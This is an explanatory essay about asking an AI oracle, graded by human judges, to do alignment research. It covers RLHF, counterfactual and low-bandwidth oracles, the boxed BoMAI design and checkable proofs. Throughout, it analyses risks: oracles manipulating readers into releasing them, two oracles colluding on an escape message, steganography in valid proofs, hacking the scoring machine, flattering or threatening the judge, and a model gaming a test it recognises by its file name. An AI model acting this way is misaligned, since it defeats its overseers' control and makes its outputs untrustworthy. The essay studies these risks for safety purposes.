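# Using a human-judged oracle AI for alignment research

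## What a human-judged oracle is and why one would ask it about alignment

An oracle AI is an AI system meant to affect the world only through its answers to questions. People read its answers and decide what to do; the system doesn't send emails or run machines itself. One proposal for making advanced AI safe is to build an oracle before anything more ambitious and ask it for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and to find out whether they do.

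A human-judged oracle is an AI that answers questions and learns from the grades a person, the judge, gives its answers. Suppose researchers at a developer that is about to train a new model ask the oracle, "How can we tell whether our next model is honest?" The oracle's forty-page answer includes code for a set of tests and a way to read the model's internal activity for signs that it believes something other than what it writes. In the last ten pages, the oracle argues that a model that passes both checks will stay honest later, when thousands of people use it for work that nobody tested. The judge then has to grade the answer. The grade helps the developer decide whether to rely on the method, and it is also used to train the oracle, making similar answers more or less likely.

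The judge can run the code in an afternoon. The last ten pages are harder to check. The judge can read them closely and show them to colleagues, but the only direct test of the argument is to release the model without knowing what will happen, which the developer wanted to avoid.

### How human grades train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that has already learned to predict large amounts of text, and it goes roughly like this:

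1. The model writes several different answers to the same question.
2. Judges compare the answers and mark which one is better (or give each a score).
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those verdicts. It assigns each answer a number $r$, and training tunes the numbers so that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B comes out as $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Two answers with equal numbers split the judges evenly; a gap of 2 means that about 88% of verdicts should favour the higher one.
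4. The oracle writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the oracle so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because the reward model's numbers mean little on text unlike anything the judges saw.

The reward model predicts which answers judges prefer, and training moves the oracle towards answers that the reward model scores highly. None of these steps checks whether an answer is true, which is fine if judges reliably prefer true answers.

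The method takes relatively little human time when grading is quick. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, needed about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) put the human effort at about 20,000 hours and reported that people preferred the result to a model a hundred times larger without this training. But OpenAI also pointed out that most of those tasks were easy for people to supervise. If a judge needed a forty-hour week to compare two forty-page research reports, 50,000 comparisons would take two million hours, or about a year's work for a thousand people. There aren't a thousand people to spare who could do it well. So an oracle for alignment research would have to learn from far fewer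 grades than InstructGPT did, or from much hastier ones, unless the judges had help.

### Where the grade comes from

A person reading the answer is only one possible source of a grade. Another is a later measurement of the world. If the oracle predicts that some change in training will make a model state fewer falsehoods, the developer can make the change and count. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 report from a research programme at the AI developer Anthropic, set up their experiment in this way. AI agents proposed training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery of the user, and benchmarks scored the models that came out. The attraction, in their words, was that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. (People still have to choose or build the benchmarks,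 so the human judgement moves to an earlier stage.)

In mathematics, a program called a mechanical proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, and persuasive writing can't get a false step past it. But the checker can't determine whether the theorem was the right one to prove. A proof that a model is "honest" under some formal definition is only as useful as the definition, and a person has to read the definition to judge whether it is a good one.

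The fourth source is another AI, and using one is already routine. According to *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in one of the two main approaches to alignment training today, an AI usually grades a model's actions against a written specification of good behaviour. Training then rewards the model accordingly.

Only the first of these sources makes an oracle human-judged. The judge may have help, such as tests to run or an AI that points out flaws, and the oracle still counts as human-judged as long as training uses the person's verdict. In practice, the line between human judging and AI grading is blurry, because someone has to decide whether the AI's grades are any good. When Anthropic studied how well models assess proposals for safety research, it concluded that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify.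 The human judges often disagreed, so Anthropic focused on cases where they agreed.

A developer should probably use measurements and proofs where they're available, but much of what one would want from an alignment oracle can't be measured or proved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, smaller models with deliberately planted faults, and readings of internal activity. Someone must then judge how much the stand-ins reveal about the real system, since no instrument measures this.

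### How the proposal developed

The idea predates the language models that made it practical. In the mailing-list post *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) imagined telling a machine to find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using only its own circuits and certain sources of information, and to deliver the result as a ten-page print-out. He thought this goal would be easier to specify than a goal of remaking the world according to humanity's wishes. People could then ask the oracle for cancer drugs, or for advice on how to proceed with more ambitious AI. A clinical trial can test the drug, but the decisive test of the advice comes only when someone builds the AI.

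Michael Wilson thought an oracle would be easier to build than the alternatives but still tremendously dangerous. He argued that anyone who asks it for a plan and follows it lets the machine act on the world through them. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, replied that a wise questioner could use the oracle to make later steps safer, and that an unwise one would presumably have built something worse anyway. He added that he had no settled opinion.

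*Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI safety discussion site LessWrong, credits Bostrom with the name. He later wrote the first long treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The paper examined methods for controlling an oracle and found considerable challenges even in such a narrow design. Later authors tried to remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers, for instance by rewarding it only when nobody reads the answer (a counterfactual oracle) or by letting it choose only from a short list of answers thought safe to read (a low-bandwidth oracle).

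By 2022, language models could answer questions, and RLHF offered a way to improve the answers. OpenAI's August 2022 plan had three parts: train models on human feedback, train models to help people judge other models, and train models to do alignment research. Human researchers would spend less and less time producing research and more time reviewing the AI's work. OpenAI based the plan on its belief that reviewing alignment research is substantially easier than doing it. It also acknowledged that models might learn to tell their judges what the judges want to hear.

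Leike called the target a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. The system would only have to help people make faster progress on alignment than they could alone, not solve it once and for all. His December 2022 essay lists an internet connection, long-term goals of its own, and persistent memory as things the system could do without, which comes close to describing an oracle. The system wouldn't even need to report every flaw it knew of in a proposal, if people had some other way to find the flaws. Leike wrote that people should distrust its output in any case and throw away whatever they could not rigorously check.

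The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set a more demanding target in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His "alignment MVP" is AI labour that safely does *all* the thinking involved in alignment research, at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and use it to help with the rest of the work. Aiming for an alignment MVP first therefore never rules out a success that people could have achieved unaided, and it might make success possible where they would otherwise have failed.

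This seems right as a claim about what is possible. Its practical value depends on whether the MVP is *much* easier to build than the final system or only slightly easier. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier but grants that others dispute this. OpenAI's 2022 plan listed among its limitations the possibility that the weakest models able to help with alignment research are already too dangerous to use unless properly aligned.

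### The motive, and what developers say now

One would accept such risks to save time. Carlsmith worries about a period in which AI does most of the work of making AI more capable, while the work of making it safe still depends on people, who are few and slow. Unless developers hold back or the safety problem turns out to be small, those people will run out of time. AI researchers are also already much cheaper than human ones. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of theirs at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The $4 covers use of the AI model but not the computing for its experiments.

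Developers have openly adopted the plan. In mid-2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that would build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview about the project, gives a four-year deadline for solving it. That schedule has slipped. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the date for an automated AI researcher, some months after the original deadline for solving the whole problem.

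OpenAI reports that it has reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. In the same statement, it says that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully drives its own improvement, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. Pachocki, writing the same day, named building the automated researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" as part of the company's most urgent priority. He also wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Fortune (2026), covering these announcements, noted that many safety experts fear the self-improvement that the hoped-for breakthrough depends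 on.

Anthropic is more cautious about what its systems can do so far. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes copies of its model Claude that beat two human researchers on one alignment problem, but adds that this does not make frontier models general-purpose alignment scientists. The company had picked a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems don't have. It expects that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to judging them, and it raises the prospect of an "alien science" whose results people can no longer verify.

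That prospect is the proposal's central difficulty. A developer asks the oracle because its own researchers can't answer the question, or can't answer it soon enough, but those researchers are also the available judges. If the oracle is as good as Carlsmith's definition requires, many of its best answers will be beyond what any judge could have written, so judges may be unable to tell them from convincing wrong ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on such alignment questions approval is no sign of correctness, and that training on approval leaves behind the errors that judges are least likely to catch.

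### Agents that hand in reports

Most of the systems that do research in 2026 are agents rather than oracles in the strict sense. They write code, start training runs and read the results, often for hours at a stretch. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People there still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a human to intervene at least once.

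An agent lacks the oracle's main safety feature, because it acts on computers directly instead of only through a reader. But some of its work is easier to grade, because an experiment leaves code and data that someone can use to rerun it. A person still has to decide whether to believe the conclusion the agent writes up at the end, much as with the forty pages on honesty. Chen and colleagues also found that their agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. So they required each agent to write a short paper on its method before any results came in, and had a second AI check the paper against the code.

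Even rerunning a test can repeat a mistake instead of exposing it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective) and names the file "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the name can infer the test's purpose and adjust its behavior to pass. The model would then pass every rerun, and a judge familiar with the mistakes human researchers make might not think to check the file name.

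## Oracles designed to gain nothing by manipulating the reader

The agent that named its file "scheming_test.py" made an ordinary mistake. Its report would mislead anyone who relied on it, but the agent had nothing to gain from that. A different danger is that an oracle manipulates its reader, which it can do even if every sentence it writes is true. For example, if an oracle could collect more reward with an internet connection, its forty pages on honesty might lead the developer through a series of sensible-looking steps that end with connecting it.

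Several proposals try to remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers without requiring a way to tell whether its answers are right. They do little to prevent answers that are wrong but not manipulative. The precaution still seems necessary because, as Armstrong (2013) explained in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, people who read an oracle's answers remain vulnerable to traps, social engineering and simple dependence on the machine. He still considered an oracle strictly safer than an AI that acts freely.

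### Assuming the worst about the oracle

How easily a capable AI can persuade people is an empirical question. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) avoids it by assuming the worst case. In the paper's model, the box around the oracle is perfect, so the oracle affects the world only through its answers. Someone asks a question, and the oracle picks one output from a set $\{o_1, o_2, \ldots, o_n, e\}$. Each output $o_i$ ends the episode (one round of question, answer and reward). The output $e$ eventually leads someone to release the oracle, which gives it a strictly higher reward than any other outcome.

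An oracle that maximises reward and is clever enough to find $e$ will choose $e$. The model leaves open how $e$ works. It might be a bribe, a threat, or a useful blueprint with an unwelcome side effect. Since designers can't count on the reader to resist, they must either make $e$ worthless to the oracle or make it impossible to output.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

A crude way to make $e$ worthless is to switch the oracle off, with no reward, before anyone reads the answer. This is safe and useless, because a good answer then pays no better than a bad one. The counterfactual oracle fixes the problem with a lottery:

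1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity $F$, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle writes down a number $o$.
2. A random draw decides whether an "erasure" happens. Call this event $E$ and give it a small probability $p$.
3. Usually there is no erasure. The operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read $o$.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads $o$. An automatic system waits for $F$ to take its value, looks it up in a source that the operators chose beforehand, and pays the oracle a score $S(F,o)$.

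The reward is therefore $R = I_E\,S(F,o)$, where $I_E$ equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is $p \cdot \mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E]$. Episodes in which people read the answer add nothing to the expected reward, whatever the answer contains and whatever the readers do next, so the oracle gets no reward for an escape message.

The score also has to make the honest number the best one. A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is highest when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$. Armstrong and O'Rourke's general recipe takes any strictly convex differentiable function $g$ and sets $S_g(F,o) = g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o)$. The choice $g(o)=o^2$ gives the familiar squared error, $-(F-o)^2$, apart from a term the oracle can't influence. With squared error, and writing $m$ for $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected score after an erasure is

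$$\mathbb{E}[-(F-o)^2 \mid E] = -\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) - (m-o)^2.$$

Nobody reads $o$ after an erasure, so $o$ can't change $F$, and the variance and $m$ don't depend on $o$. The oracle therefore does best by setting $o=m=\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the forecast for a world in which nobody saw the forecast.

This also removes the incentive to make self-confirming predictions. Suppose everyone trusts an oracle and it predicts that a company's shares will fall to zero. Investors and customers leave, the company goes bankrupt, and the prediction gets a perfect score. A counterfactual oracle can't raise its score this way, because its score depends on what the shares do when the prediction stays hidden.

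The drawback is that people use the forecast after seeing it, which can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate this with a toy experiment on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company $i$ makes a profit of $26-i$. If the forecast is public, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, on the erased episodes alone. Its error went to zero on those episodes but not on the public ones, because publishing the forecast changes the profit. For example, a company that would have made 6 gets a forecast of 6 and then makes $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$. Every other forecast is off in the same proportion. The only public forecast that would come true for this company is 10.5, and an oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts would have an incentive to find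 it.

The operators also have to find out the true answer after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment, or there will be no result to score the oracle's answer against. And they must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this, and its best answer would then be a forecast for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence the erasure was meant to remove.

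### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle cannot output $e$ because it can only pick an answer from a list $L$ that its designers believe is safe to read. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This estimate would be a guess because nobody knows the length, but a cautious designer can guess low. Even picking one project out of a million conveys only about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text.

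People read this oracle's answer before it receives its reward. If it is asked which share in a list $L$ will do best next week, its reward could be $(|L| - r)/(|L| - 1)$, where $r$ is the chosen share's rank at the end of the week and rank 1 is best. The reward is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. But announcing the choice may push up that share's price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

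Rewards must also stop at the end of each episode. An oracle that collected reward over many questions could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking for the rest. But if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of an escape message, and both collect a larger reward if it works.

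The most interesting suggestion for research concerns which project to fund. A funder who only follows the oracle's advice has nothing to compare the result with. So the funder pays for both the recommended project and another drawn at random from the list, and rewards the oracle according to how much better the recommended one turns out. The comparison can be entirely subjective. A human therefore judges the low-bandwidth oracle, but does so by grading the work that followed its advice. The oracle cannot argue for its choice, although the recommended team can still write a persuasive report.

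Limiting an adviser to a short list of answers doesn't stop it from giving bad advice either. An adviser that can only name legal chess moves can't persuade its reader to release it, but it can make its reader lose the game. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training some chess advisers to help the player win and others to make the player lose, then assigning one at random without telling the player which kind it is. A hostile adviser would have to find moves that look good to that particular player but fail a few moves later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended obvious blunders. The experiment could measure how likely the adviser must be to be friendly before the player benefits from listening. The paper doesn't run the experiment, and it calls the oracle approach only moderately promising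 and likely to work for just a short time.

### Shutting the judge in with the machine

Neither of these designs lets a person read and grade a long answer, which an alignment oracle would usually need. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) keeps the human grade and restricts the judge instead. Its agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who is the judge. The agent prints text on a screen, and the judge types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. "Myopic" means the agent plans only for reward in the current episode.

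The informal argument is that the agent can't affect the outside world until the judge leaves the room, and by then the episode is over and its rewards are settled. So no plan for gaining money, allies or power outside can raise the reward that the agent is planning for.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter point out a hole in their own argument. The computer stores the rewards in memory, which can be changed. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, calls silicon "a famously mutable substrate". The agent might trick the judge into starting something, once outside, that later alters the memory cell holding the reward. Whether the agent would have a reason to do this depends on whether it has learned to believe that its reward is the number the judge typed or the number in the memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell,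 both beliefs fit its experience equally well.

The design favours the harmless belief by penalising memory. The agent considers a huge set of world-models, which are programs that predict its observations and rewards. Each starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the amount of memory the program may use for events *during* an episode and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, ten extra memory cells cut a model's starting weight by a factor of about a thousand. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks how the outside world responds to the agent's actions.

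The results rest on these assumptions:

- The true environment is among the world-models the agent considers, and the set of policies it considers includes that of a human mentor, who sometimes chooses its actions so that it can learn.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which this episode's reward depends on outside events that the agent caused this episode uses more memory than the true model.
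- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on the outside world in that way. Their safety theorem shows that as the memory penalty becomes more severe ($\beta \to 0$), the probability that the agent plans with benign models in every episode after some point approaches 1. A companion theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the human mentor would.

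Both guarantees hold in the limit. The safety theorem doesn't specify when the turning point comes and covers nothing before it, which is a serious gap if an agent could do something irreversible early on. The paper argues informally that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. That seems plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. The first assumption also makes the algorithm require far too much computation to be practical, since it has to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. As evidence for the memory assumption, the paper reports that successful agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks used more memory in larger environments, and describes this as a proof of concept.

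The theorems also provide no assurance that the answers are right. The reward is whatever the judge types, so BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and training favours correct answers only as far as the judge can recognise them. Within the room, the agent could raise its reward by flattering or misleading the judge, or by threatening to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this threat weak, because the judge could defeat it by leaving the room and doing nothing.

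They also argue that deception by such an agent isn't dangerous, because people can recover from it by trial and error. If a convincing solution turns out to be faulty, the judges learn from it, and in the next episode they can ask for the best argument against the next proposal. This works when the fault comes to light without doing too much harm. It is much less reassuring for alignment, where people might take a convincing but faulty method out of the room and use it to build an unboxed system. The result could be a disaster even if BoMAI had no ambitions outside the room.

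### What such an oracle could tell an alignment researcher

A counterfactual oracle needs an outcome that a machine can score without human judgment, and some alignment questions have one. For example, a developer with 200 ideas for changes to training could ask how many false statements the model resulting from each change would make on a fixed test. The developer would commit to running the training whenever the oracle's answer is erased. With a 1% chance of erasure, it would expect to run about two of the 200 experiments and get forecasts for the rest, which would be a large saving if the forecasts are good.

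Formal proofs are suitable too, because a proof checker can score them immediately. But the checker only verifies that a proof is correct. In a discussion of using oracles for mathematics, one participant pointed out that he could easily hide messages in a valid proof by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps. A counterfactual oracle would gain nothing from such messages, though an ordinary oracle might have a use for them.

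But the last ten pages of the answer about honesty have no such outcome. To score them after an erasure, the developer would have to release the model and watch it, perhaps for years. Most questions one would want an alignment oracle to answer are probably more like this than like the count of false statements.

Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for ways around such limits. Entrants had to suggest safe and useful questions for a counterfactual or low-bandwidth oracle. Armstrong's example adapted the funding scheme to AI safety. The low-bandwidth oracle names a team A, the funder picks a team B at random, and the oracle earns its reward if people judge after a year that A did better. For the counterfactual oracle, the funder promises that if an erasure happens, they will choose both teams at random, fund them for a year and compare them. The oracle is asked which team it expects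 to beat the others most consistently.

One of the winning entries, by William_S, is closer to everyday alignment work. People take a plan for building an aligned AI and list possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one line, and they pick another at random. They think about both for a set time, judge which was more useful, and reward the oracle if it was the one it picked. A line that exposes a fatal flaw counts as very useful. This looks practical, and the oracle's answer is far too short to contain an argument. But the help is modest, because the oracle can only choose among lines of criticism that people have already thought of, and the reward still depends on whether they recognise a fatal flaw when they examine it.

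### Predicting what people would have written

Wei Dai won the counterfactual half of the contest by proposing that the oracle predict the best posts that will appear over some future period on the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers publish. If an erasure happens, the oracle's operators wait for the period to end, then score the prediction by its similarity to the posts that readers voted highest. If there is no erasure, they read the predicted posts right away. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong wrote that the best counterfactual suggestions, like this one, had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done the work.

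This design is appealing because the oracle's predictions can be scored against the posts researchers actually write. No judge approves the text before the reward, so persuasive writing earns nothing extra unless the real posts would also have been persuasive. If the oracle could predict a year of posts in an afternoon, alignment researchers would gain most of a year. But accurate predictions would contain only what they were going to produce anyway, including mistakes that would have fooled the whole forum.

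*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes the general method behind this. The method is supervised learning, in which a model learns to match correct examples, with two added requirements. People must produce the example without being influenced by the oracle's answer, and the training questions must be chosen at random after the oracle has answered. The people may see the question, so whenever an erasure happens, a developer could ask a team of its best researchers, "How can we tell whether our next model is honest?" The oracle's answer stays in protected memory while the team writes its own. A simple program then measures the distance between the two texts, and that distance is used to train the oracle. Because the oracle can't predict which answers will be used for training, good performance on the hidden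 answers is strong evidence about the quality of the ones people read.

One contest entry proposed improving this design by letting the team consult the oracle on smaller questions, so that the answer can be better than unaided people could manage. Replies to the entry objected that the person who writes the comparison text is now reading oracle output, so the answer to a small question could steer that person towards a main answer that is easier to predict. In the worst case, every answer is a convincing argument for returning that same argument, and the oracle's answer matches the comparison text perfectly at every level. Hiding the oracle's answers to the small questions as well would solve this, but people would then have to do all the work themselves, and they would soon run out of time because the number of questions grows exponentially with each layer.

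### How manipulation could come back

The predictions describe the world after an erasure, and that world may contain other manipulators. A contest participant called cousin_it raised this about an entry in which people write a message to their past selves and the oracle predicts it. If a hostile AI emerged during the period and wrote the message itself, or some of the forum posts, an accurate oracle would deliver that AI's text to readers in the present. If each message can include a prediction of the next one, text from a hostile AI decades away could reach the present through a chain of shorter predictions. Armstrong awarded $150 for the point. The discussion produced a partial fix, which is to stop using oracles for N days whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an erasure. This prevents the long chain, but a single prediction could still contain a hostile AI's text. Another participant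 replied that the hostile AI would have to work in its own world to benefit itself in a different one, which it might not do.

The low-bandwidth oracle has a milder version of the same problem. A hostile AI might be about to take control and willing to give the oracle the maximum reward. If one option on the list would stop that AI, the oracle gets more reward by recommending a different option, which could be an innocent-looking research project.

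Other people's oracles can also influence what a counterfactual oracle learns. Suppose several firms each run one to forecast the same market, with separate random draws. When one firm's forecast is hidden, traders still read the others, so each oracle learns from a world that the rest have influenced. To prevent this, the firms would have to share their random draws, which competitors have little reason to do.

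A simple measure of similarity, such as counting shared words, is hard to attack, but it gives nearly full marks to a report that matches the team's except for a missing "not" in the conclusion. A trained model can compare meanings better, but some strange text might cause it to report a perfect match. Dai noted this weakness in his own entry and suggested falling back on something simpler. People would probably notice crude exploits, because the oracle writes its answer before the random draw and the same strange text would turn up in answers they read. But they would then be reading text that training had optimised against a machine's judgement, which is a new risk.

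A deeper objection is that the scoring system is a physical machine that the model could hack. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued, in reply to Dai, that making it hard to hack is the boxing problem again, because the system would still be looking for ways around the barrier. In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, a discussion thread on the design, a critic who made a similar argument added that nobody can check for hacking directly, since the design depends on not looking at the hidden answers. Another commenter answered Turner that ordinary training wouldn't push a model towards such hacking. Dai eventually took a less reassuring view, that training might produce either a model that tries to make the true distance small or one that tries to make the scoring machine report a small distance. The two behave identically until one of them gets a chance to hack the machine, so the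 developer can't tell from the scores alone which one training has produced. Even the first model could reduce the true distance by breaking out and changing what the team writes.

In all the designs discussed here, a system that pursues exactly the reward its designers specified would gain nothing by manipulating the reader. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the contest's comments to arguing from incentives in this way. He wanted an argument that training will *find* a model that doesn't manipulate. The lack of a reward for manipulation doesn't establish that, because a model might learn to care about later episodes, or about something else that happened to go along with high scores. The designs remove one reason for manipulation but can't rule out that a trained system has others. Removing that reason is still useful, since a system that gains directly from manipulating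 its reader is presumably worse.

Finally, erasures take a lot of resources, and the oracle learns slowly if they are rare because it learns only from hidden answers. The original design also gives a reward of zero whenever people read the answer, and commenters in the *problems with counterfactual oracles* thread worried that a learning algorithm would treat these zeros as evidence that its answers were bad. Skipping the update in those episodes should fix that, and training the model beforehand on ordinary data would reduce the number of erasures it needs.

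The human labour is harder to avoid. If five researchers need a month to write a comparison answer, a thousand erasures take more than 400 years of one person's work. With a 1% erasure rate, that work also yields about 99,000 answers that people can read, at roughly one working day each. This would be worthwhile if anyone had 99,000 alignment questions worth a month of a team's time, but a developer with a few hundred such questions would get only a handful of erasures at that rate. Letting a judge read and grade the oracle's own answer would take less work, but it would put a reader back between the answer and the reward.

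## Which alignment questions people can check

A developer using a human-judged oracle has it answer research questions, then checks whether the answers are right. This saves work only if checking an answer is easier than doing the research to find it.

A human-judged oracle can help with an alignment question only if checking an answer is easier than producing one, and easy enough for the judges the developer has. Suppose a team would need ten years to invent a sound test for honesty and two years to establish that someone else's test is sound. Checking is five times faster than inventing, but it still takes too long for a developer who must decide about its next model within months.

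### Problems whose answers are quick to check

Computer science has an exact version of the distinction between finding an answer and checking one. Suppose some pairs among 100 researchers refuse to share a room, and we want to know whether everyone can be put into three rooms without putting any such pair together. There are $3^{100}$ possible assignments, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, which is too many to try. But checking a proposed assignment only means going through the list of pairs, which has at most 4,950 entries.

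Yes-or-no problems of this sort make up a class called NP. A problem belongs to NP if there is a checking procedure $V$ that takes the input $x$ (the list of pairs) and a proposed certificate $c$ (the room assignment) and behaves as follows:

- If the right answer for $x$ is yes, $V$ accepts at least one certificate whose length is at most a polynomial in the length of $x$.
- If the right answer is no, $V$ rejects every certificate.
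- The number of steps $V$ takes also grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of $x$.

The class P contains the problems that some procedure can solve from scratch in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, as Leike noted in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. If they do, some problems have a quick check but no quick solution. (Not everyone is sure. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, put the chance that the two classes are the same at 10 to 15%.)

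The second condition is useful to an oracle's judge because it rules out false acceptance, the approval of a wrong answer. Even a hostile oracle couldn't propose an invalid room assignment that would pass a check against the list. But this protection covers only "yes" answers. If the oracle reports that no assignment works, nobody knows of a short certificate that would prove it in general. Alignment has claims of both kinds. If an oracle claims that some prompt makes a model reveal its password, the prompt is the certificate and the judge can run it, but the judge has nothing similar to run if the oracle claims that no prompt does.

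For most research, NP is only an analogy. Unlike the procedure $V$, which never errs, judges make mistakes. A problem in NP also comes with an exact statement of what counts as an answer, and the definition concerns how the work grows with the size of the input, not how many hours a person needs to check one particular report. Someone in the discussion of Wentworth's essay added that people who think a lot about P and NP often get the intuition that verification is easier than generation from problems in NP, which all have quick checks by definition, so the intuition isn't evidence about whether a question outside the class has one.

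### A proof that nobody had to follow

Formal mathematics is the part of research closest to NP. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because there are so many steps, a computer does the checking, and most mathematicians use software called Lean for this. People used to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. An oracle could plausibly attach a formal proof to many of its mathematical answers.

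On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude, and it came as about 17 million lines of Lean. At one line a second, without sleep, a judge would need more than six months just to read it. Yet the very next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics declared full confidence in the proof. They had confirmed four things:

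1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Every step of the proof is valid.

Machines did nearly all the work on the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the library's statement, and several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere. One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under half an hour (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

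Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it by machine. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had reached 265 pages. The draft still reduced the result to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proved outright. By then, Rubinstein's own machine checks of the Lean code had all passed. So a judge can be right to accept an answer they can't follow, as long as a trustworthy machine can check it.

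People still had to check the first item on the list. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood trivial ones, has real part ½. The statement also predated the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit what they were able to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported on the project that had added it to the library.

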